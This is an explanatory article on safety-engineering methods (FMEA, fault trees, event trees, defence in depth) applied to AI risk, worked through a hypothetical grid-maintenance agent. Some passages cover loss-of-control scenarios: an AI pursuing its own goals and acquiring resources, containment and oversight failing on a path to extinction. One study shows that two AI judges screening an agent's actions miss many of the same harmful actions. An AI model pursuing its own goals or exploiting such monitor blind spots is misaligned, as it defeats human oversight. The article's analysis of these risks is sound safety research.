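# Safety engineering and complex-systems theory in AI risk analysis

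## What safety engineering and complex-systems theory are, and how they reached AI

Safety engineering is the discipline of working out how a system could cause harm and changing it before anyone is hurt. Safety engineers work on aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants, railways and medical devices. Complex-systems theory is a looser body of work, from physics, ecology, sociology and other fields, about systems whose behaviour depends on how their many parts affect one another. Since about 2016, researchers have applied both to advanced artificial intelligence, mostly to study how an AI system might cause a disaster and how to prevent one.

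Safety engineering interests people who study AI risk because of its record in older industries. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives the fatality risk of commercial jet travel in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. AI has no comparable record, and it is far from clear whether aviation's safety methods would work for AI.

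### Loss, hazard, failure, accident and risk

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system, or affected by it, find unacceptable, such as deaths or a days-long blackout. An accident is the unplanned event that causes the loss. A hazard precedes the accident, and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. For example, an aircraft that has strayed onto the wrong runway is in a hazardous state even if the runway is empty. The definition covers only states of the system because designers cannot control the weather or the traffic, but they have a good deal of control over which states their own system can enter. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI.

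*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "hazard" differently, for any source of danger, including the toxic materials in a chemical plant. In Leveson's sense, the hazard would be toxic material outside its tank, which designers can try to prevent even though the plant needs the chemicals.

A component fails when it stops doing what it is meant to do, and a failure mode is one way that can happen. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Following an international standard, the National Academies count a system as safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level society accepts for that use. The threshold for the same aircraft differs between carrying paying passengers and military service. Calling a system safe therefore depends partly on a social judgement that no engineering method can supply.

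Accidents can happen without any part failing, although many do come from failures. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, when a tractor-trailer drove across the highway in front of it. The car did not brake, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. Dobbe quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings that Tesla had not designed the automated control system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system could not do so. The design also let the driver stop paying attention to the road for long periods. Dobbe calls the vision system faulty, which is fair in ordinary speech, but the fault was in what Tesla had designed it to do, so more reliable copies of the same parts would not have prevented the crash.

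Car makers now have a standard for cases of this kind, ISO 21448. It covers risks that arise when a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities, or when people misuse it in ways the designers could have foreseen.

### From missile parts to whole systems

The oldest of the methods in use today is failure modes and effects analysis, for which the US military published a procedure in 1949. Engineers list the components of a system, ask how each could fail, and trace what each failure would do to the whole. NASA used a version for the Apollo programme, and car makers adopted it in the 1970s. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced separate standards for ships and aircraft with a single one.

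A Bell Telephone Laboratories report of 15 September 1962 on the launch controls of Minuteman, a nuclear missile, introduced the fault tree, a diagram that works back from one unwanted event to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Under Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from the early 1960s, seven contractors then had to work out how likely a Minuteman was to launch by accident. Two of the plan's ground rules required analysts to assume that failures occur at random and to take as their baseline a system "properly connected and properly operated". These rules are reasonable for relays and switches, but taken literally, they leave little room for a design that is wrong from the start, as in the Florida crash.

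Engineers of the time thought about interactions as well as broken parts. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a handbook that adapts the method to aircraft, gives the example of a leak in an engine's fuel line. A reliability analyst asks whether the leak is bad enough to push the engine out of tolerance. A safety analyst must also ask when in the flight the power was lost, which engine-driven equipment was lost with it, whether the thrust is now lopsided, how far the aircraft can still fly, and whether the fuel will catch fire. Boeing's engineers were asking such questions decades before AI researchers did.

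Fault trees spread from missiles to nuclear power, aerospace and chemical plants, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* recounts. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees to estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents and drew heavy criticism for its estimates. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in some systems because the parts interact in such complex ways and with so little slack. From 2004 Leveson set out a systems approach that treats safety as a control problem and looks for danger in commands and feedback as well as in broken components.

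### Why interactions can matter more than parts

Analysts who study components one at a time assume that they can understand a system by combining what they learn about each part. This works for a mechanical clock and, in a different way, for a gas, whose molecules are so numerous and move so randomly that averages describe them well. Dobbe borrows the term "organised complexity" for the systems in between, whose parts are too interdependent to study separately and too regular to treat as random.

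Predictive policing, one of Dobbe's examples, is such a system. Software trained on past arrests sends officers to certain neighbourhoods, where they then make more arrests, and those arrests become training data for the next version. A programmer can adjust the model until its outputs pass a fairness test, but the feedback loop will continue because the officers' actions also introduce bias, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

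A property is emergent if a whole system has it but none of its parts has it alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika, following Leveson, describe safety as emergent. They object to searching for a "root cause" because tracing one chain of events backwards misses feedback loops and causes that act only in combination. They prefer to ask how each factor contributed, including factors outside the machine such as the organisation's safety culture, the cost of adding safety features, pressure from competitors, and operators who have seen so many false alarms that they ignore a real one.

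This is persuasive as an account of accidents, but if everything may contribute, an analyst has no natural place to stop looking for causes. Hendrycks and Mazeika also use the point to argue that safety researchers need not show a direct link between their work and a particular failure. That may well be right, but it makes it harder to refute claims that a piece of research improves safety.

### How AI researchers took the ideas up

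Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for machine-learning researchers, and their subject was existential risk, which they define as risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They complained that the literature on it relied on "inchoate hazard analysis", and offered a vocabulary from established industries in its place. The core is a formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

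The multiplication signs mean only that the terms interact. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika sort AI research the same way. Alignment research reduces the hazard, since it aims to keep AI systems from having dangerous goals or deceiving people. Monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness against attacks and unusual situations reduces vulnerability. Work on the surrounding institutions can reduce all three.

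An extended version of the formula divides the product by the ability to cope. If people lost control of a strong AI system, that ability might be zero, which would make the risk infinite. This is a clear enough warning, but the formula is a weak tool for setting priorities because it makes every existential risk infinite and so cannot rank them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability by the number of nines. For an event with success probability *p*, the number is *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each further nine cuts the probability of failure to a tenth. If an existential catastrophe strikes at a constant average rate, one more nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average, which is why they see no steeply diminishing returns. But the measure requires a value for *p*, and nobody has measured *p* for a catastrophe that has never happened. The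 measure also conflicts with Leveson's view that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, unless one counts the nines of the whole system, including people, rather than those of its components.

The paper also collects design principles that many industries share. These include defence in depth (using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail), giving each agent only the permissions its task needs, and dividing duties so that no single agent controls the system. An appendix provides X-Risk Sheets, which researchers can use to examine how their own projects affect existential risk.

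Dobbe's chapter takes seven lessons from Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* and argues that AI safety research has focused too narrowly on algorithms and their objectives. One lesson is that reliable software is not necessarily safe. Leveson traced nearly all serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors, meaning that people had not worked out what the software should do. Another lesson is that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, most press coverage focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. The safety board named her role as the probable cause but also faulted Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of its drivers and its safety culture.

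Dobbe's gravest case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the hazard would have been apparent if the designers' model of the system had included the effects of a false accusation on a family. This is plausible, but it is a judgement made after the event, and Dobbe warns elsewhere in the chapter against judging operators with hindsight. Such examples show that the systems view can explain an AI accident, which is easier than foreseeing one. Dobbe also calls it naive to think that the strategies transfer straightforwardly to AI, whose flexibility makes it hard to say what constraints a system should obey.

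Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, asked which existing risk assessment techniques companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should adopt. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs as well as or better than humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Koessler and Schuett started with techniques from an international standard on risk assessment and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100. They then dropped techniques that deal only with business risks, neglect rare but extreme events, or aim to make people reliable at routine tasks, along with many designed for hardware. From the rest they chose ten, favouring those that handle complex interactions, bring together people with different expertise, and help with an uncertain future.

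| Technique | What the analysts do | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Develop several possible futures and look for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Work back from one risk by asking "why?" until the answers run out | Recommended |
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories and look for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draw causes and consequences, with their interactions | Recommended |
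| Delphi technique | Collect and collate expert judgements, mostly forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how events would affect one another's likelihood | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Draw the causes and consequences of an event, with the controls on each side | Recommended |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Look for ways in which controls could fail to have the desired effect | Encouraged |
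| Checklists | Answer set questions before a recurring decision | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Rank risks by consequence and by likelihood or vulnerability | Strongly recommended |

Koessler and Schuett graded the techniques by their own judgement, based on standards and literature rather than trials at AI companies. The three techniques with the highest grade sort risks, forecast them and rank them, but do not show how a particular system would go wrong. STPA, which grew out of Leveson's work, comes closer to showing this, but it takes a long time to learn and apply. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise companies to begin with bow tie analysis, even though it ignores interactions between causes, and to use STPA for complex issues. This is sensible advice for a company with no formal risk assessment. They add that all ten techniques together would not be enough without testing the models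 themselves for dangerous capabilities.

The list does not include failure modes and effects analysis or fault trees. Koessler and Schuett thought these methods might be too simple for catastrophes with many interacting causes, and they expected hardware failures to matter much less in AI. But they said companies should reconsider the hardware methods if AI systems become part of critical infrastructure, and techniques for routine human work if employees come to oversee a dangerous AI system.

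### The grid-maintenance agent

An electricity grid meets the infrastructure condition, and the National Academies list grid control among safety-critical systems. In this hypothetical example, an AI agent maintains the software of a regional grid. All the figures are invented.

The agent proposes and applies 10,000 software changes a year. An automatic checker screens each change, and then an engineer approves or rejects it. If an approved change causes trouble, a rollback function can undo it. With 250 working days a year, 40 changes arrive each day, so a single engineer working eight hours without a break would have twelve minutes for each.

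The losses to avoid are a long blackout and the deaths it could cause. A failure could lead to them, for example if the checker crashes and lets a change through unexamined. The grid can also become hazardous without such a failure. Suppose the agent adjusts two programs in different parts of the grid so that each disconnects customers a little sooner when a power shortage threatens. Each change is sound by itself, so the checker, which tests them separately, passes both, and the engineer finds nothing wrong with either. The grid is now in a hazardous state, though it may run that way for months. Then, on a cold evening, a power station drops out and both programs disconnect customers at once. Together they cut demand far too much, the remaining generators shut down to protect themselves, and the region loses power in seconds, before anyone can roll back the changes.

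## Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a system. The analysts, ideally from several professions, list the components, or the steps if they are studying a process. For each one, they write down its function and every failure mode they can think of. They then look for the causes of each failure mode and trace its effects up to the whole system.

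Next, the analysts score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for difficulty of detection, where 10 means that people will probably not notice it in time. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = Severity × Occurrence × Detection

The number runs from 1 to 1,000, and the analysts usually deal with the highest numbers first.

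The scores need definitions so that different teams mean the same thing by a 7. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) takes its definitions from a 2016 report on radiation therapy by American medical physicists. An occurrence score of 1 means the failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and a 10 means more than 5%. Severity runs from "no effect" to "catastrophic". A detection score of 1 means a failure has less than a 0.01% chance of going unnoticed, and a 10 means more than 20%. The first round of scoring ignores existing safeguards so that they do not bias the analysts, and later rounds take them into account.

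A full analysis of the grid-maintenance agent and its safeguards would take many pages, but four rows with invented scores are enough to show how the method works.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Mislabels equipment in the maintenance records | Repair crews lose time | 4 | 7 | 6 | 168 |
| Checker | Crashes and lets a change through unexamined | A faulty change may cause a blackout | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |
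| Engineer | Approves a faulty change when short of time | Local loss of power | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| Rollback | Cannot restore the earlier software | A short blackout becomes a long one | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |

Even this much is useful. An operator who filled in the last row would realise that the rollback function could be broken for months before anyone needed it and noticed. A monthly test would reveal a fault sooner and lower the detection score.

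FMEA is much less useful for analyzing the winter blackout in which two programs disconnected customers at the same moment. No component failed, so the FMEA table has no row for the blackout. An analyst could add "tests changes only one at a time" as a failure mode of the checker, but would first have to identify the interaction by some other method.

### The objection to risk priority numbers

In the grid table, the minor failure scores higher than the severe one. Wrong labels, which waste a repair crew's afternoon, score 168 (4 × 7 × 6), while a crashed checker, which could black out a region, scores 162 (9 × 3 × 6).

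This happens because the scores are ranks. Severity 8 is worse than severity 4, but multiplying the scores treats it as exactly twice as bad, and there is no reason to think it is. Detection is 6 in both rows, so the comparison comes down to 4 × 7 = 28 against 9 × 3 = 27. The minor failure ranks higher because its occurrence score is 2.33 times the other's, while its severity score is lower by a factor of only 2.25.

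Real quantities can give a very different ranking. Suppose the checker lets a change through unexamined five times a year, at an average cost of €1 million each time, allowing for the chance of a blackout, and the agent mislabels equipment 80 times a year, at €2,000 each time. The checker's failures, which ranked second, then cost €5 million a year, about thirty times the €160,000 cost of the wrong labels.

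Mercolli and colleagues question whether simply multiplying the scores is meaningful, and they mention problems with how the products are distributed. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products, with none between 900 and 1,000. They also warn that the scores are subjective because reliable data is often missing, and that the RPN can vary widely as a result. In the grid table, if an analyst scored the occurrence of wrong labels as 6 instead of 7, the RPN would be 144 instead of 168, and the order would change.

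Teams can avoid some of this by checking severity scores first and closely examining every failure rated 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. The list of failures is usually more useful than the scores.

### Neural networks have no separate parts to list

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which discusses FMEA alongside STPA, describes FMEA as a fairly reductive, divide-and-conquer approach. FMEA needs components with stated functions, because a component fails when it stops performing its function. A relay, for example, is supposed to open and close a circuit. A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and no individual number is assigned a function. An analyst therefore has few components to list below the level of the whole network.

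In *HySAFE-AI*, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025) give three reasons why failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is poorly suited to neural networks. FMEA treats a component as either working or failed, but a network's errors are statistical deviations in continuous internal representations. It assumes that analysts can trace causes to effects, which they cannot do through millions of interacting parameters. It also assumes that behaviour is stable over time, but a network's behaviour depends on the sequence of inputs and on its surroundings.

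Because it is difficult to look inside the network, an obvious alternative is to treat it as a single component of a larger system. There would be a good case for this even without that difficulty. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that AI products combine models with other models, datasets and user interfaces, so studying the model alone is important but not sufficient.

Mercolli and colleagues took this approach with a hospital workflow in which physicians interpret software output, such as suspected tumours marked on a scan, before deciding on treatment. To show why a hospital should not simply trust such software, the researchers trained a network to outline the liver, using scans of 131 patients. The network performed well on test images. They then altered an image slightly, in the direction that most increased the network's error. The change was hardly visible, but the outline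 became clearly worse.

The analysts therefore assumed in their FMEA that the model was unreliable, and they did not need to know how the network worked inside. They scored an unstable model 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, for an RPN of 240, the highest in the analysis. A hardware failure at the same step got 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. A second round of analysis could lower the unstable model's detection score, because a wrong output harms the patient only if the physicians also miss the mistake. The analysts stress that the scores are illustrations and that nobody should reuse them.

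The reply is convincing for a model with one narrow job whose output goes to an expert. Even then, Mercolli and colleagues warn against relying on the physicians as the only barrier, and recommend that hospitals regularly run their own tests with faulty and deliberately misleading inputs. A general-purpose agent is much harder to treat as one component. The grid-maintenance agent can write almost any program, so "writes a faulty change" covers a huge range of failures with very different effects, and the analyst has no obvious way to know when the list is complete.

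Pitale and colleagues, who all work at the chipmaker Nvidia, looked partly inside the model. They analysed a design for a self-driving car built on foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Older self-driving systems have separate modules for seeing, predicting and planning, while this design is one trained system that turns camera images into a planned path. It still has large blocks that engineers designed for specific tasks, one each for compressing the images, predicting how the scene will develop and planning the car's path.

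For each block, the analysts matched AI failures to FMEA's traditional guidewords, such as "incorrect value" and "missing value". Hallucination, for instance, is an incorrect value, and it might make a car brake for a pedestrian who does not exist. This is a sensible compromise because the blocks have functions, even though the numbers inside them do not. But the method requires access to the model's architecture, which a company that rents a closed model may not have.

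Pitale and colleagues scored eight failures, first without and then with added safeguards. Five of them show the pattern:

| Failure | S | O | D | RPN | RPN with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom obstacles caused by storing numbers less precisely | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Training data too old to include new kinds of vehicle | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 | 54 |
| Physically impossible manoeuvre, such as a 90-degree turn at motorway speed | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
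| Misunderstood text command | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Corrupted training data | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | 40 |

Across all eight, every failure with a severity of 10 ranks below every failure with a severity of 9. That may be the right order to address them in, since the severity-9 failures also have higher occurrence scores. But the order comes from multiplying scores that are expert judgements.

There is more reason to doubt the right-hand column. The safeguards include a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs and a checker that rejects paths a car could not physically follow. Pitale and colleagues changed only the detection scores, lowering all eight to 1. Some of these changes are odd. For example, one safeguard is a training technique that helps the model tolerate less precise numbers, which should make failures rarer but would not help anyone notice them. Pitale and colleagues also report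 no test of the safeguards they designed, so the fall from 252 to 63 is their own forecast.

This lack of testing is common in the field. Martinez, Eguia and colleagues, in *Fault Tree Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2023), reviewed 24 sources that applied the two methods to systems with AI components and concluded that the proposed approaches needed more evidence from evaluations.

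### Failure lists drawn from observation

Researchers can also collect failures instead of imagining them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* for systems in which several language models work on a task together, each in its own role. They gathered 1,642 traces from seven such frameworks, each trace a record of what the agents wrote and did during a run. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) lists 14 failure modes in three categories.

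The first category, system design, includes agents that disobey the task specification, repeat steps or lose track of the conversation. The second is misalignment between agents, for example when one does not ask for clarification it needs or ignores what another has told it. The third is verification, where agents check the result badly or not at all.

Six experts developed the list by reading 150 traces. Agreement between annotators reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Cemri and colleagues then used OpenAI's language model o1 to label traces on a larger scale. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77, somewhat lower than the agreement between human annotators. Most of the labels come from o1, so the figures for how common each failure mode is are less certain. This hardly affects the claim that the 14 failure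 modes exist, since people found them.

The list has had some practical use. Cemri and colleagues tested fixes for the failures they found and report improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%. They also say the list is not exhaustive. An earlier version of the study, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 failure modes in four categories, based on five systems. The number 14 therefore depends partly on how the researchers grouped the failures and on which systems they studied.

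Later work suggests that MAST's categories apply fairly well to new systems, with gaps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three cases in which groups of agents made forecasts. In one, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, which fits MAST's category of misalignment between agents. In another, later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance, which is a clear verification failure. The third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint, did not match any single entry.

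MAST fits less well when agents do not share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep private information, as agents from different companies might. Three of MAST's failure modes, including the loss of conversation history, do not arise in this setting. Other failures have no counterpart in MAST, such as "undiscovered capability", where an agent's useful ability is never found.

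An operator who split the grid agent's work among several agents could use MAST to suggest initial entries for the failure-mode column. But MAST contains only failures that researchers have already seen, mostly in tasks where a failure does little damage, and it cannot supply the severity scores for a power grid. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which discusses MAST, points out that checking every agent is not enough to check the whole system, and that errors can also pass from one agent to the next.

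### A failure-mode analysis of human extinction

Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to study. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki instead try to analyse it by reasoning about what would have to go wrong. They say this is not a standard FMEA, and they give no scores for occurrence or detection and no probability of extinction. They do keep the engineering method's practice of breaking a disaster into steps and asking how each could happen and what might stop it.

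They consider three permanent outcomes: the death of all humans, a collapse of civilisation from which recovery is impossible, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. For an AI system whose behaviour departs from its designers' intentions, they then describe six barriers that might fail on the way to such an outcome:

1. Alignment fails, so the system does not respect the intended goals or limits.
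2. Evaluation misses the danger, perhaps because testers examined components separately.
3. Containment fails. The system need not escape, since operators may grant it broad access because that is convenient.
4. Governance fails, for example when a company recognises a risk but deploys the system because it expects competitors to go ahead.
5. Intervention comes too late, or stops one component while others keep running.
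6. Preservation or recovery fails, so that the damage becomes permanent.

The order is only an illustration. Misuse, for instance, can begin with a system that does exactly what its user wants. People might also lose influence gradually, without any sudden disaster, through a long series of decisions to hand authority to machines, each reasonable at the time.

Sienicki and Sienicki also set out how the probabilities fit together. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *E* any of the three permanent outcomes, and *Q* the probability of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. Then

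P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

The second term covers cases such as a gradual loss of influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a probability of 10% and that *Q*, the probability that humanity would avoid a permanent outcome after one, is 90%. The first term is then 1%. If a safeguard halves the probability of catastrophe, mainly by preventing the milder ones, *Q* for the remaining catastrophes might be 84%. The first term would still fall to 0.8%, although anyone who looked only at *Q* would think the safeguard had made things worse.

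The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it is correct whatever AI turns out to be like. The analysis also shows that each step in an argument for extinction needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI failure could spread through a power grid or a financial system would not show that it could kill everyone, let alone that survivors could never rebuild. Discussions of AI risk often overlook this distinction.

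Much of the rest of the analysis is assumption. Sienicki and Sienicki classify extinction as a permanent loss because they assume no successors would carry on humanity's prospects. They cite research on misspecified goals, accidents and failures in connected networks, but acknowledge that the step from these mechanisms to a permanent outcome is speculative. They draw the six barriers from argument and existing literature. An engineer analysing a pump can check the list of parts against the drawings, but no such drawings exist for a future AI catastrophe, so nobody can tell whether an important barrier or pathway is missing. The analysis also assigns no scores, so it cannot identify the weakest barrier.

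Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that researchers measure narrower quantities, such as the probability that people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time, or the probability that they stop it once they detect it. The grid operator could estimate the probability of detection by planting faulty changes in a test copy of the system and counting how many the engineer catches. To use such a result in an argument about extinction, researchers would have to state and defend the assumptions that connect one engineer's performance to a far larger disaster.

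## Fault trees and layered defences

A fault tree works backward from an accident to its causes, the opposite direction from failure modes and effects analysis. The analyst puts one unwanted event, called the top event, at the top and its immediate causes underneath. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until reaching basic events that need no further explanation.

Gates show how causes combine. Any one cause is enough under an OR gate, while all of them must occur under an AND gate. In an oil and gas pipeline example from *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023), one kind of corrosion requires water in the pipe AND an acid medium, which can be hydrogen sulphide, oxygen OR carbon dioxide.

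A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event, so without any one of them the rest would not be sufficient. The corrosion example has three, each pairing water with one of the gases. Analysts also look for minimal path sets, which are groups of events whose absence is just enough to prevent the top event. The pipeline has two, one containing only water and the other containing all three gases. Drying the pipe would therefore be enough by itself to prevent corrosion.

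The smallest cut sets usually deserve the most attention. If a cut set contains a single event, that event alone can cause the accident, however many safeguards the designers have added elsewhere.

### A fault tree for the grid-maintenance agent

For the grid-maintenance agent, the top event is a long blackout caused by a software change. A simple tree, written as a list, looks like this:

- A software change causes a long blackout (AND)
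  - The agent proposes a harmful change
  - The checker passes it (OR)
    - The checker has crashed
    - The checker has no test for this kind of fault
  - The engineer approves it (OR)
    - The engineer is short of time
    - The engineer's screen does not show the problem
  - Rollback fails (OR)
    - The stored copy of the earlier software is damaged
    - The blackout spreads before rollback finishes

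The tree has eight minimal cut sets, because there is one way to get a harmful change and two ways for each of the three safeguards to fail (1 × 2 × 2 × 2). One consists of a harmful change, a crashed checker, a hurried engineer and a damaged copy of the earlier software. Every cut set contains four events, so on this tree three or fewer of these events cannot black out the region.

An analyst who has probabilities for the events in the tree can also calculate how often the failure at the top will occur. Those probabilities are hard to estimate, and the ones here are invented. One change in 1,000 is harmful. The checker fails to stop a harmful change with probability 0.1, the engineer fails to stop it with probability 0.2, and rollback fails with probability 0.1.

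At an OR gate, the analyst works out the chance that at least one cause occurs. If the checker is down for 4% of changes and, independently, lacks a suitable test for 6.25%, it fails with probability 1 − (0.96 × 0.9375) = 0.1. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, provided that the events are independent, meaning that one of them does not make another more likely. For a year's work:

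- 10,000 changes × 0.001 = 10 harmful changes
- 10 × 0.1 = 1 harmful change passes the checker
- 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 get the engineer's approval
- 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 also defeat rollback

The result is 0.02 accidents a year, or one every 50 years.

### Event trees and bow ties

An event tree works forward from a starting event, such as a reactor losing coolant, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the Reactor Safety Study the first large-scale use of event trees as well as fault trees.

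Starting from the ten harmful changes that the grid agent proposes each year, the event tree has four endings:

| What happens to the harmful change | Times a year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The checker stops it | 9 | None |
| The checker passes it and the engineer rejects it | 0.8 | None |
| Both let it through and rollback works | 0.18 | Short disturbance |
| All three safeguards fail | 0.02 | Long blackout |

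The event tree gives the same figure for blackouts as before, but it also includes near misses, which the fault tree leaves out. The operator should expect a short disturbance about once every five and a half years. If three occurred in the first year, the operator would have good reason to doubt the estimates without waiting decades for a blackout.

A bow-tie diagram joins the two diagrams, with one critical event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. For the grid, the critical event could be a harmful change going live, which happens 0.2 times a year. The checker and the engineer belong on the left because they prevent this event, while rollback belongs on the right because it limits the damage.

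*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the same layout to a global catastrophe. The right-hand side includes an AI pursuing its own goals and acquiring new resources, along with barriers such as human oversight, a prepared response to incidents and an internationally coordinated shutdown. The diagram makes it easy to see which barriers come too late to prevent the critical event. However, a barrier shown in the diagram may not be available in practice. For example, no internationally coordinated shutdown of an AI system has ever taken place.

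### Defence in depth and common-cause failure

The grid operator relies on defence in depth. Its three safeguards each fail at least one time in ten, but together they seem to stop 998 harmful changes out of 1,000. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster, while ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a chance of one in ten billion if their failures are independent.

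The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of layered defences. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. The model is easy to remember, but it doesn't show how often the holes line up, which determines the probability of an accident.

Common-cause failure makes safeguards fail together more often. Suppose the grid's checker, the engineer's screen and the rollback function all use one database of how the grid's equipment connects. If the database is wrong, the checker tests a change against the wrong grid layout, the engineer sees the same wrong layout, and rollback sends the old software to the wrong equipment. In the fault tree, "the database is wrong" appears under all three safeguards. This creates a ninth minimal cut set with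 only two events, a harmful change and a wrong database.

Suppose the shared cause defeats all three safeguards in 5% of harmful changes, and the original probabilities apply to the rest:

- 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 harmful changes a year meet the shared cause, and all of them become accidents
- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 do not meet it
- 9.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.019 of those become accidents anyway
- 0.5 + 0.019 = 0.519, or about 0.52 accidents a year

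The operator should now expect an accident roughly every two years instead of every 50.

The second calculation also makes each safeguard worse, with the checker now failing for 14.5% of harmful changes instead of 10%, but this explains almost none of the increase. If the overall failure rates stay at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, with the shared cause responsible for 0.05 of each, the expected rate is still about 0.50 accidents a year. An operator who tested each safeguard separately would therefore get the same three results whether the grid could expect an accident every 50 years or every two years.

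Rollback is the most misleading of the three because it looks reliable in routine tests but often fails when it is needed. In the calculation with the shared cause, harmful changes go live 0.69 times a year and lead to 0.52 blackouts a year, so rollback fails in about 75% of the cases that need it. A bow-tie diagram can hide this problem because it puts the shared cause's effects on opposite sides.

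The calculation also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the engineer's error rate would reduce accidents only from 0.519 to about 0.51 a year. A new safeguard that failed half the time, but did not use the database or share any other weakness with the existing three, would reduce them to 0.26. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that in AI research, a technique that fails more often can be more worth pursuing if it fails in different circumstances.

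### Measured failures of independence

Software engineers learned about this problem well before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They obtained 48 acceptable programs from five coding agents, using many different models and three programming languages, and ran each program on the same million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so using different models and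 programming languages did not remove the common cause.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups had no failures. Backups can therefore be useful even when their failures are not independent.

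The closest measurement to the grid example comes from Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, who studied safeguards that screen an AI agent's actions before they take effect. One safeguard was a list of 174 fixed rules. The others were language models acting as judges. Yang counted how many of 560 actions that deserved blocking each safeguard missed:

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
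|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

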